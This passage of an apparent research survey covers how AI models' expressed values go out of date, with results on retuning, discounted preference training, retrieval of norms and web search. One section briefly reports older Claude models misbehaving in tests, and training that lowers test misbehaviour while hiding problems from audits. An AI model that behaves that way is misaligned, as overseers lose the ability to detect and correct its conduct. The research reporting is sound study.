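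A new view may take time to spread even after it reaches the web. Li and colleagues found that models often predicted a given month's Wikipedia facts best only after training on web crawls from several years later.

### Text written by earlier models

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 release contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate for English-only pages was 33%.

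Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives a much lower figure of 10% for English pages in July 2026. Both teams used the same detection tool. Pew reports the share of pages that the tool flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for the tool's errors, added a second detector for English and left out pages with little text. It isn't clear how much each of these choices contributes to the gap.

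For continual pretraining, the more relevant Pew figure is that more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed signs of AI authorship. A developer who selects only new pages will therefore collect a larger share of AI-written text than one who uses a whole crawl.

A page published in 2026 may come from a model whose training text ended in 2024, so it can express older attitudes than its date suggests. Suppose people write two thirds of the new pages about immigration levels, and 29% of those pages favour a decrease, the same share as in Gallup's 2026 poll. The hypothetical 2024 model from earlier writes the other third and favours a decrease 50% of the time. Then 36% of all the new pages would favour a decrease, 7 points above the public's figure.

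This example probably exaggerates the problem, because the detectors also count pages that AI has only edited. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an article presumably keeps their own argument, which may be up to date. A developer who removes every page with signs of AI, as Microsoft AI tries to do for deliberately generated text, risks losing those current opinions too. Relying on university and government sites would reduce the share of AI-written pages to about 6%, according to Visokay and colleagues, but the model would then learn new norms mainly from institutions.

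## Retuning models as preferences change

A developer can also update a model without new pretraining by repeating post-training with newer material. This *retuning* needs far less data than pretraining and affects expressed values more directly, because the developer can choose how the model should answer a question instead of relying on web text. But much of the post-training material was never meant to teach values, and it can be older than the model.

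### What a developer has to refresh

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. An answer written in 2023 reflects the attitudes of the person or model that wrote it, so updating the examples means writing or generating new ones.

A preference label records which of two answers a rater thought was better. It goes out of date when today's raters would choose the other answer. To update it, the developer has to ask people again.

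Written principles are easy to edit, but an edit alone does not change the model. The developer must also use the new document to produce training material or judge answers, and then train the model again.

*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of research on updating models, calls it impractical to rerun this whole process whenever a regulation or cultural norm changes. It describes the aim of an update as satisfying current preferences while preserving behaviour that earlier versions got right. Developers can try to preserve that behaviour by penalising departures from the earlier model. The penalty protects useful habits, but also any outdated judgment that nobody has identified. Retuning can still damage good behaviour, so developers need to retest what they trained earlier. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) does this in experiments that train a model on one set of preferences and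 then another, and test it on both after each stage.

### Where a model gets its stance

*Value Drifts* tracked models' stances during post-training. From 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries, the researchers selected 550 that call for a value judgment, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each model answered every prompt five times at regular points in training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave each verdict. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

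In one study, researchers fine-tuned versions of four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, each on one of two public collections of example answers. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca consists of tasks and answers generated by another early OpenAI model. Neither collection was designed to teach values, but both changed the values the models expressed. Training on WildChat made the smallest Llama model 38 points more neutral on immigration, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca made the same model 15 points more supportive of immigration and barely changed its neutrality.

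The difference comes from the collections. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, and 62% of a sample of those were refusals, which were typical of GPT-3.5. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. A developer who tunes a new model on old conversations can therefore reproduce an old chatbot's way of handling politics, even if the pretraining text is recent.

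The next stage, training on preference labels, changed the models' stances much less. With UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, support for abortion, immigration and climate action rose by 1 to 27 points, depending on the topic and training method. *Value Drifts* calls such changes minimal, which seems too strong for the largest of them. The effect was probably small because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. New labels of this kind wouldn't teach a model a new norm even if every rater held it, because the raters don't choose between the new norm and the old one.

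To test what labels can do when the answers really disagree, the researchers had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data the supporting answer was always the preferred one, and in the other version the opposing answer was. They then compared three training methods:

- *PPO* first trains a separate model to predict which answers raters prefer. It then rewards the language model for answers that score well, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.
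- *DPO* skips the separate model. It directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model.
- *SimPO* drops the comparison with the starting model. It aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, and once the preferred answer leads by that margin there is little left to learn.

The table gives the change in the preferred stance, in percentage points, for the smallest Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat.

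| Topic | Stance the labels preferred | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Climate action | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

The same labels could therefore reverse a model's politics or barely change them. *Value Drifts* concludes that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans toward and only partly instils one it doesn't lean toward. The immigration results fit that conclusion, but on abortion and climate, labels opposing the model's leaning produced the larger shift.

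The comparison between methods is also less clean than it looks. DPO ran at twenty times the learning rate of the other two, in line with common recommendations, so some of its larger effect may come from bigger adjustments to the weights. Nor does PPO always preserve the earlier stance. In models first tuned on Alpaca, opposing labels raised opposition to immigration by 37 points under PPO and 26 under DPO. (The paper prints identical changes for its Llama and Qwen models in this condition, so at least one set is presumably a mistake.)

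The choice of data seems to matter most when a developer is trying to update a norm. New example answers should express the new norm, and the labels should cover pairs of answers that differ on it. *Value Drifts* adds that a later post by Josh Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google's Gemini, whose safety behaviour came mainly from supervised fine-tuning.

### Bringing out what a model already knows

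A model may be trained on text about a recent change and still answer as if the change hadn't happened. In *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues found this with factual questions. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, such as who held a certain title, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training text ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

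They then fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model on 5,000 questions with the answers that were right in 2022. On other questions, drawn from different Wikipedia pages, its score against the 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.9 out of 100. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The model improved no more on test questions that resembled the training ones than on those that didn't, so it can't simply have memorised the new facts. The fine-tuning seems instead to have taught it which answer to give from those it already knew. Stating the year in the prompt, along with five examples, worked almost as well (27.4).

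Values might behave the same way. If a model has read both an older and a newer view of some conduct, a few thousand examples could be enough to make it express the newer one. Zhao and colleagues tested only facts, though, and no Wikipedia table lists which moral judgment belongs to which year. Tuning also can't bring out a view that the pretraining text didn't contain.

The same effect can make a model more out of date. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Natural Questions, an older set of questions and answers, its answers shifted toward the facts of 2017. They suspect this reflects the dataset's age. A developer who reuses old tuning data may therefore undo some of what the model learned from newer pretraining text.

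### Giving old preferences less weight

Developers often collect preference labels over several years. If opinion changes during that time, raters will have preferred one answer early on and the other later. Ordinary DPO treats the disagreement as noise and gives every label the same weight.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a version called non-stationary DPO that reduces a label's weight as it ages. Suppose a rater preferred answer *a* to answer *b*. Let *q* be the probability of an answer under the model in training and *r* its probability under the starting model. Then

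*h* = τ × [log(*q*(*a*) ÷ *r*(*a*)) − log(*q*(*b*) ÷ *r*(*b*))]

measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred answer. The constant τ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Ordinary DPO minimises the sum, over all labels, of

−log σ(*h*), where σ(*h*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*h*))

This loss is large when the model favours the rejected answer and close to zero when it strongly favours the preferred one. The new method multiplies each label's loss by a discount:

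γ^(*T* − *t* − 1) × [−log σ(*h*)]

Here *T* is the present time step, *t* is the step in which the rater gave the label, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest labels come from step *T* − 1, so their exponent is 0 and their weight is 1. As γ approaches 1, the method turns back into ordinary DPO. With γ at 0.9 and the same number of labels in each of 100 steps, the weights are:

| Age of label, in steps | Weight | Share of total weight on labels this old or newer | Same share in ordinary DPO |
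|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 47% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 69% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 89% | 21% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 51% |

If raters reversed their preference 21 steps ago, ordinary DPO would still learn the old preference, because 79% of the labels reflect it. The discount on older labels puts 89% of the weight on the new preference.

The effect of discounting older labels depends on the length of a step. Suppose a developer collects equal batches of labels in June of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and raters prefer an answer recommending less immigration as often as Gallup's respondents wanted a decrease (55%, 30% and 29%). Ordinary DPO pulls the model toward the average, 38%. With γ at 0.9, discounting lowers that figure to 37% if a step is a year and to 31% if it is a month.

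Son and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial problem with 20 labels in each of 100 steps. The preferences behind the labels stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. Discounting predicted the preferences of step 101 much better than ordinary DPO. Discarding all labels beyond a certain age reached the same accuracy as discounting but took more training. Values of γ from 0.5 to 0.9 gave similar final results.

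They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on preferences that they changed over time. In one test, the preferences shifted step by step from those of American survey respondents to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The discounted version identified the final preference more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods. Adding the date to each prompt made no real difference. In another test, the labels switched abruptly from one automatic rater to another. Discounting helped by as much as 20 points when the switch was recent and reversed nearly all the labels, but made little difference when the switch reversed 70% or fewer. Discounting did no harm when preferences stayed the same.

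These tests show that the method works when preferences drift in a known way, but none used labels that people had actually given at different dates. Some also gave the method information that a developer wouldn't have. For one group, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the simulated change. Their mathematical analysis likewise assumes a known limit on the total drift. For a simplified type of model, the upper bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, compared with the square root in the usual guarantee for unchanging preferences. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many labels instead of 4.

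The method also needs the date of each label, which NVIDIA's documentation for HelpSteer3, for example, doesn't record. It applies a single discount to every question, though some norms change quickly and others hardly at all. On immigration, labels from 2020 would match public opinion in 2026 better than labels from 2024 would, but the method gives the 2020 labels less weight.

A new label that differs from an old one does not always reflect a real change of mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in details such as their number of children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks, and six of the cases came up twice in every session. On average, people changed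 their answer to the same case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult.

Some participants seem to have simplified their reasoning, considering fewer features as the sessions went on. Others varied without a clear pattern, perhaps because of tiredness or inattention. Models trained to predict the least consistent people's choices made more errors, and those errors increased with time. Discounting older choices would treat all of these changes as newer information about values. With many raters, random changes mostly cancel out, but a shared tendency to get tired and take shortcuts wouldn't. Keswani and colleagues argue that developers need to know why a preference changed before deciding whether a model should follow it, and choices between two options don't show that.

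The later, similarly named *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) also builds a decay over time into preference training, but it deals with what a user wants later in a conversation, not with changes in public opinion.

### Nine centuries as a test

Shifts in values take years, so it is hard to wait and see whether an updating method works. *ProgressGym* instead uses 38 gigabytes of historical text from 1221 to 2022, including books, laws, newspapers and speeches. For each of nine centuries, the researchers trained two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on that century's text. They then used about 3,000 examples, which GPT-4 had judged to be free of opinions and of references to any period, to teach the 18 models to answer questions.

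These historical models stand in for the people of each century. A method for updating an AI model meets them in order, collects their preferences and retrains its own model. The score depends on a list of 19 numbers that summarise a model's answers to moral questions, such as how much weight it gives to loyalty or to not deceiving people. There are three tasks:

- *Follow*: stay close to the values of the current century.
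- *Predict*: get close to the values of later centuries as well.
- *Co-evolve*: influence the stand-in for humanity, which learns from both the next century's model and the AI's answers, without holding it back from the values that later centuries actually reached.

The researchers compared two strategies. The simpler one retrains the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive, and the other extrapolates from past centuries' preferences to the next. For example, if the stand-in preferred answer B in one century (scored −1) and answer A in the next (+1), a straight line through those scores gives +3 for the century after, a strong preference for A. A more elaborate version fits a curve to the scores from three centuries. The table gives the best score for each strategy. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

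| Task | PPO, current values | PPO, extrapolated curve | DPO, current values | DPO, extrapolated curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 4.3 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Predict | 23.3 | 29.5 | 31.7 | 30.1 |
| Co-evolve | 38.6 | failed | 36.7 | 39.0 |

The best method in the prediction task made no predictions and only updated the model to match current values. Extrapolation improved PPO's results considerably, but in the co-evolve task it damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. The researchers describe the results as exploratory, and most of the differences under DPO are small.

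The historical models are also doubtful evidence of past values. Nearly all the text is in English, and the researchers acknowledge that the models reflect historical changes in values only to a limited extent. When asked about God and the king, the thirteenth-century model generates the answer that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king to be appointed by God, which is the wording of a modern textbook. This is probably because the model is built on a modern Llama model, which may also have affected the results of the experiments with novels.

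A deeper objection is that the predict and co-evolve tasks assume later values are better, although *ProgressGym* describes its approach as strictly value-neutral, with no assumption about the direction of moral progress. The tasks give a higher score for getting closer to the values of later centuries, and *ProgressGym* calls this a "measure of progress". The abolition of slavery makes the assumption attractive, but people in any century would tend to see history as progress toward their own values because they judge it by those values.

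Even if most past change was progress, continuing the trend might not be. A straight line through Gallup's immigration figures for 2020 and 2024 would put support for decreasing immigration at about 69% in 2026, but the actual figure was 29%. *ProgressGym* notes that new moral concepts seem to have driven much of history's progress, and extrapolating answers to a fixed list of questions can't produce a new concept. For now, *ProgressGym* is more useful for testing whether a method can keep up with changing values than for deciding how those values should change.

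### Training on a written document

Some leading developers publish and revise documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since 2024. Developers usually put such a document into practice by fine-tuning the model on examples of behaviour that fits it.

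A model trained only on examples has to infer the principle behind them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) therefore added a step between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model learns from machine-written texts that discuss a document stating the principles. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which document the texts had discussed. This suggests that a developer could revise a principle and change how a model interprets its existing examples, without replacing all of them. The method probably works best when the examples are compatible with both versions of the principle. Examples that plainly contradict the new version would still need replacing.

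In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They measured harmful behaviour by older Claude models, not outdated social attitudes. Training on cases much like those in the test made the models misbehave less often on that test but didn't improve the results of separate audits. The researchers consider this kind of training risky because it makes problems harder to detect without doing much to remove them.

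Less obvious training material worked better. Training Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably also helped, though they looked nothing like the tests. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough. The best results came from teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others, or from training it on fuller descriptions of Claude's character.

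If social norms work the same way, a developer who wants to update a model's view of workplace harassment, for example, should train it on the reasons for the change as well as on approved answers, and test it on questions unlike the training examples. A model trained on the exact wording of Gallup's questions might match the latest poll but still express the old view when a user asks for help with a letter about immigration.

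Anthropic's results show that some methods can carry over to very different situations, at least in older models, but not that this happens reliably whenever a developer revises a principle.

An update can also affect behaviour it was not meant to change. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers trained models on cases where selecting by sex is appropriate, such as animal breeding, and then asked them about gender equality at work. They found that behaviour that is right in one setting can carry over to another where it is wrong. Retuning for a new norm carries the same risk. A model that learns to use a reclaimed word the way the community that reclaimed it does might start using the word where it is still an insult.

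### Who decides on an update

For a closed model, the developer decides when to retune, which questions to cover and whose judgments to use. A few employees can have a lot of influence. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic, told an audience at Yale Law School that he had helped write Claude's constitution. Raters also influence the model, but only by judging the pairs of answers that the developer gives them.

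Developers can ask the public what principles a model should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang and colleagues gathered principles from a representative sample of Americans and trained a model on them. But answers from a single consultation, like any other training material, reflect the time they were collected. To keep the model current, the developer would have to repeat the consultation, decide how often to do so, and decide what to do when new answers conflict with old ones.

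Sometimes a model's values change without anyone deciding to change them. A team that chooses WildChat because it improves a model's ability to follow instructions also makes the model more neutral on immigration. Such a change wouldn't appear in a published constitution. Outsiders can compare two versions of a constitution, but they can rarely see the example answers and preference labels that a company used.

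Anyone with enough computing power and skill can decide how to retune an open-weight model. *Thomson* (2026), a study of how to adapt existing models for "sovereign AI", retuned two models' positions on contested geopolitical topics. Their agreement with the intended positions, as scored by a panel of five AI judges, rose by about 75 points out of 100. Their general ability scores changed by no more than one point, and refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 points. A model can therefore take on quite different politics and otherwise seem much the same to its users. A government or company could retune an old model to match what its public now thinks, or to express the government's or company's own views instead.

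## Retrieving current norms when the model answers

A developer can give a model newer material without changing its weights. When someone asks a question, retrieval finds documents outside the model and adds them to its prompt. The same model can therefore answer one question with last month's poll in its prompt and the next with nothing newer than its training text.

### One question from start to finish

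Suppose someone in December 2026 asks a model whose training text ends in summer 2024, "My town may sponsor more immigrant families. Would most Americans approve, and should I support it?"

The system first decides whether to look anything up. If it does, a model usually turns the question into a query, such as "American opinion immigration levels 2026". The query goes to a web search engine or to a *curated store*, a collection of rules, laws or survey results that somebody chose in advance.

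Many stores rank their entries by meaning. An *embedding model* turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is

(*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists as vectors. If each list had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) would have a similarity of 0.96 to an entry at (4, 3) and of 0 to an entry at (4, −3).

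The system then places the best few texts in the prompt, and the model writes its answer. If one of those texts is Gallup's June 2026 poll, the model can answer the first half of the question correctly, but the poll doesn't settle the second half.

If the same user asks only for help wording a letter to the town council, the system may not search, because nothing in the request seems to need new information. The letter will then reflect the attitudes the model learned in training.

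### Matching a story to a principle

Moral questions often come as stories that may share hardly any words with the relevant norm, whereas a question about who runs PayPal shares the word "PayPal" with the page that answers it. Han, Yeom and Kim (2026), in *IREA*, give the example of someone who stops contacting a friend after a series of slights. The relevant norm is about keeping your distance from a friend who consistently treats you disrespectfully, but the story may never mention respect, and its incidental details can make it resemble unrelated norms.

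The early systems mostly avoided this problem because their questions were short. In *Revision Transformers*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) wanted to let users correct a model's values without retraining it, partly because those values go out of date. They attached an editable store of corrections to the language model T0. When a user asked "Should I travel by plane?", the system looked for the most similar entry, such as "Traveling by plane is bad for the environment", and put it before the question. If no entry was similar enough, the system could tell the user and ask for a correction.

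On a large collection of everyday moral judgments, T0 agreed with the recorded verdict 63% of the time alone and 86% of the time with a store of 398,468 entries. A selection of 29,825 entries worked equally well, and adding about 3,000 corrections for cases the system still got wrong raised agreement to 91%. However, Friedrich and colleagues simulated these corrections with other judgments from the same collection instead of getting them from users, so many test questions probably had a close match in the store.

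*Align on the Fly* (2023) retrieves established rules instead of users' corrections. Its store holds 957,778 rules, and adding or deleting one requires no training. Retrieval improved most of the 15 tested models' scores on multiple-choice questions about law and morality. But GPT-4 wrote 675 of those questions from rules like those in the store, so they mainly test whether a model can find and apply a rule, and don't test whether the rule matches what people now think.

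### What IREA retrieves and how much it helps

Because stories and rules are written differently, Han and colleagues rewrite both in the same form before matching them. A language model reduces each text to a *situation*, the morally relevant circumstances, and a *behavior*, the action someone took or that the rule recommends. The story about the friend becomes, roughly, "a friend repeatedly treats you disrespectfully" and "avoiding the friend". The system then finds the rules whose rewritten versions are most similar to the story's and gives them to the answering model with the original story.

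The system was tested on 1,466 moral dilemmas from the Scruples dataset and 1,818 stories from NormAd, which asks whether someone's behavior is acceptable in a particular country. Each story had one rule that counted as the correct match, and the table shows how often the system found it.

| Texts rewritten | Scruples, ranked first | Scruples, in top ten | NormAd, ranked first | NormAd, in top ten |
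|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21% | 49% | 21% | 71% |
| Rules only | 20% | 48% | 25% | 79% |
| Stories only | 31% | 65% | 28% | 86% |
| Both | 35% | 66% | 30% | 91% |

Most of the improvement comes from removing the stories' incidental details. Even so, the correct rule ranks first only about a third of the time. One failure involved a man who ended a relationship because his partner never trusted him. The rewritten story kept a detail about a photo on the partner's phone, and the system retrieved a rule about taking intimate photos of an ex.

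Han and colleagues then checked whether the retrieved rules improved the models' verdicts. Here are the percentages of correct verdicts for two of the three models they tested:

| Rules in the prompt | Scruples, Qwen 2.5 7B | Scruples, GPT-4o-mini | NormAd, Qwen 2.5 7B | NormAd, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 70.7 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| Best match | 67.9 | 71.8 | 92.9 | 95.3 |
| Five best matches | 71.0 | 78.0 | 91.4 | 95.4 |
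| The story's own rule | 79.0 | 86.2 | 95.3 | 97.9 |

These gains are large, but the store contained a rule written specifically for each test case, which no real store would. Scruples has no rules of its own, so Han and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write one for each story.

Another test used 2,000 rules drawn from a separate collection of moral disputes, which is a better guide to ordinary use. Given the five rules that best matched each case, Qwen's score on Scruples rose from 57.8% to 65.4%, while GPT-4o-mini's rose by less than a point, to 71.4%. With only the best-matching rule, GPT-4o-mini's score fell to 66.4%, four points lower than with no rule. A model that already judges fairly well seems to gain little from rules that only roughly fit the case.

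Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *NORMCRAFT* that retrieval can make answers worse. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the three closest matches from about 2,000 statements of cultural norms. On one set of questions about life in other cultures, the share of answers that mentioned a relevant norm fell from 81% to 45–50%, depending on the search method. On another set, it fell from 52% to about 50%. A collection of that size probably has nothing useful for many questions, and the model may then base its answer on an irrelevant norm.

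Zhang and colleagues raised the figures to 82% and 77% by training a second model to write out the norms that apply to a situation. But this approach loses retrieval's main advantage for keeping values current, because the second model's norms are in its weights and will go out of date unless somebody retrains it.

None of these studies compares norms that changed after a model's training with norms that stayed the same. They show that retrieval can supply a missing rule, which is easier than replacing a view the model already expresses.

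### Whether models act on what they are given

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can pick up norms they couldn't have learned in training. A model controls a newcomer in a simulated café who has to order or sit down and then leave. The other characters follow a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as leaving only by the left door. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the researchers test whether the model can complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

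Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. The models' stated beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that characters had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief through 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it, and revised it only after it was penalized itself. Fine-tuning a small model raised its success rate from zero to 13.7%, but its beliefs still barely responded to what others did.

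But when the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%. This suggests that retrieval could help if the retrieved text states the norm outright. A page of comments by people who follow a new norm without stating it may have little effect.

NormGym's norms are arbitrary by design, so a model has no reason to resist them. Moral questions are different, because training has usually given the model a view already. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, a paper that appeared in its final form at a 2026 conference, measured how firmly models hold such views. They told seven models to answer two standard values questionnaires as 200 different people, with randomly chosen ages, religions, occupations and countries. For each moral concern they calculated

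inertia = 1 − *H* ÷ log₂ 6

*H* is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how evenly they spread over the six options. Inertia is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks all six equally often.

Fairness scored 0.50 and avoiding harm 0.46, and about 90% of answers on both concerns fell on two neighbouring options. Loyalty, authority and purity scored between 0.17 and 0.20. The personas' religion strongly affected how much weight the models gave tradition, although Lee and colleagues suspect that some of this effect was stereotyping.

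If retrieved documents affect a model's answers as personas do, a new norm about religious custom would change them more easily than a new view of harm or unfair treatment. Many recent moral changes, including those behind #MeToo and Black Lives Matter, are disputes about what counts as harm or unfair treatment. But Lee and colleagues tested only personas, and a retrieved poll or rule may work differently because it gives the model information rather than someone to imitate. Some of the agreement between personas about harm may also be accurate role-play, since people of most backgrounds think it wrong to hurt a defenceless animal.

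The models in that study are now old (they include Claude 3, GPT-4o and Llama 3), and the effect may depend on who made the model. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 15 models, which measured how consistent each model's moral answers were within a single persona. Consistency varied more than tenfold across models, and model family explained almost all of the variation. The size of the shift in answers between personas varied much less.

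Inertia in a model's values isn't always a fault. Lee and colleagues argue that a model should keep the same position on harm and fairness whoever is asking, but vary its position on matters where human populations differ. A model would be dangerous if it stopped objecting to cruelty because it retrieved a page in favor of cruelty.

### Reporting a majority view and adopting it

A model can score high in these experiments without any change in its values. NormAd tests whether a model can judge if behavior is acceptable in a named country, and the model can answer correctly by reporting that country's norm. In the Scruples test the model gives a verdict, but the prompt supplies rules to guide it. Without those rules, the model returns to its old verdict because its weights haven't changed.

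A simple experiment could test whether a model only reports the opinions it retrieves or also adopts them. Researchers would give an old model either Gallup's 2024 poll, in which 55% of Americans wanted less immigration, or the 2026 poll, in which 29% did. They would then ask the model what most Americans think and, separately, whether the country should reduce immigration. If the model only reports opinions, only its first answer would change to match the poll. If both answers did, the model would be basing its judgment on whatever document it received, even an outdated or slanted one.

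For many purposes, it is enough for the model to report current norms. Someone planning a speech to the town council needs to know what the audience thinks, and can form their own opinion. Reporting isn't enough when the model makes judgments that users don't see, such as how to word a letter or which comments to remove from a forum. A retrieved rule could help in those cases, but only if the system is instructed to look for one each time.

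### Who fills the store, and with what

Whoever chooses the documents decides which norms count as current. In Friedrich and colleagues' design, each user chooses them, so the model's answers reflect that user's values, whether or not they are up to date. In *Align on the Fly*, the researchers chose them. Over 99% of their store is Chinese law. The rest comes from Chinese school textbooks, the codes of conduct of 57 companies and associations (one entry covers accepting gifts at the financial firm S&P Global), and 1,000 explanations of everyday norms written by GPT-4. If a store's owner publishes it, outsiders can read it and object to particular entries, which is an advantage over storing norms in a model's weights.

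Retrieval stores also go out of date. The similarity formula doesn't use dates, so a rule from 1995 can rank as high as one from last month. This is manageable for laws, because legislatures repeal them on known dates that official databases record, but social norms are not formally repealed. Surveys have dates, but their data can be old. *Self-Alignment* (2024) steers models by putting World Values Survey answers from 2017 to 2020 into the prompt as examples. According to *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), the survey's most recent wave ran from 2017 to 2022. A system that retrieved that wave today would present attitudes at least four years old as current.

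When sources disagree, how a model should respond depends on why they disagree. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected 458 questions with their search results and had experts label the kinds of disagreement. When the question was how many countries recognise same-sex marriage, the sources gave 35, 37 and 38 because they were written at different times. In that case, the model should use the newest figure. If the sources hold conflicting opinions, it should summarise each side neutrally.

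The models often handled conflicting opinions badly. With an ordinary prompt, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately only 36% of the time. When it failed, it had usually given only one side or clearly favoured one. The figure rose to 73% when the model first had to identify the type of conflict.

A changing norm is hard to classify as either outdated information or conflicting opinion. Suppose a search returns an article from 2012 that opposes same-sex marriage and one from 2026 that supports it. If the model treats the older article as outdated information, it takes a side in a moral dispute. If it treats the two as conflicting opinions, it may present a view that few people still hold as one side of a live debate. Telling these cases apart would require data on how many people hold each view today, which several dated polls could provide but two articles can't.

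### Web search in deployed assistants

Most people who use retrieval do so through an assistant that searches the web, not through a store of norms. The web covers far more subjects than such a store and changes daily, but nobody has checked its pages for use as a source of norms.

*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash with either Google search or a store built from four large collections of cultural information. The model answered multiple-choice questions about customs and norms more accurately with search. The store lacked many of the relevant facts, and in two of its sources between a fifth and a quarter of the entries were about the United States. It also often returned text about the right country but the wrong situation, or the right situation but the wrong country.

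However, on questions that invited the model to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype, Gemini did so considerably more often with search than without it. When people from ten countries rated how culturally informed the model's stories were, neither approach made a detectable difference. Looking up a norm evidently helps a model answer questions about it more than it helps the model write as someone who follows that norm would.

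An assistant may also search without reading the pages it finds. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, on 225 facts that had changed after its training cutoff. In 54% of the cases where it searched, it opened no page and relied on the short extracts in the search results. In August 2026 it confirmed that Alex Chriss ran PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. In their controlled tests of seven model set-ups, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened.

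Putting the correct page directly into the prompt mostly solved the problem, but the small Qwen3-8B still endorsed the old club for 8 of 49 athletes. Measurements inside the model showed the new club leading at first and the old one overtaking it in the final layers. If training can outweigh a plain statement of which team someone plays for, it could presumably outweigh a page about a contested norm. That error would be harder to notice because there is no official record to check the answer against.

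Search results represent some people's views more than others'. In Miroyan, Wu and colleagues' *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of more than 24,000 comparisons between search assistants, users generally preferred answers that cited community platforms. Forums may pick up a new norm sooner than an encyclopedia does, but their members, like the people who wrote the training text, are not a cross-section of the public. A recent page can also express outdated attitudes, since an older model may have written it.

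## Whether model advice and writing change people's opinions

Value-lock is a concern only if models favour older or established positions and people's opinions move toward what models tell them. Researchers have tested both conditions, but almost always separately.

### A preference for whatever is already in place

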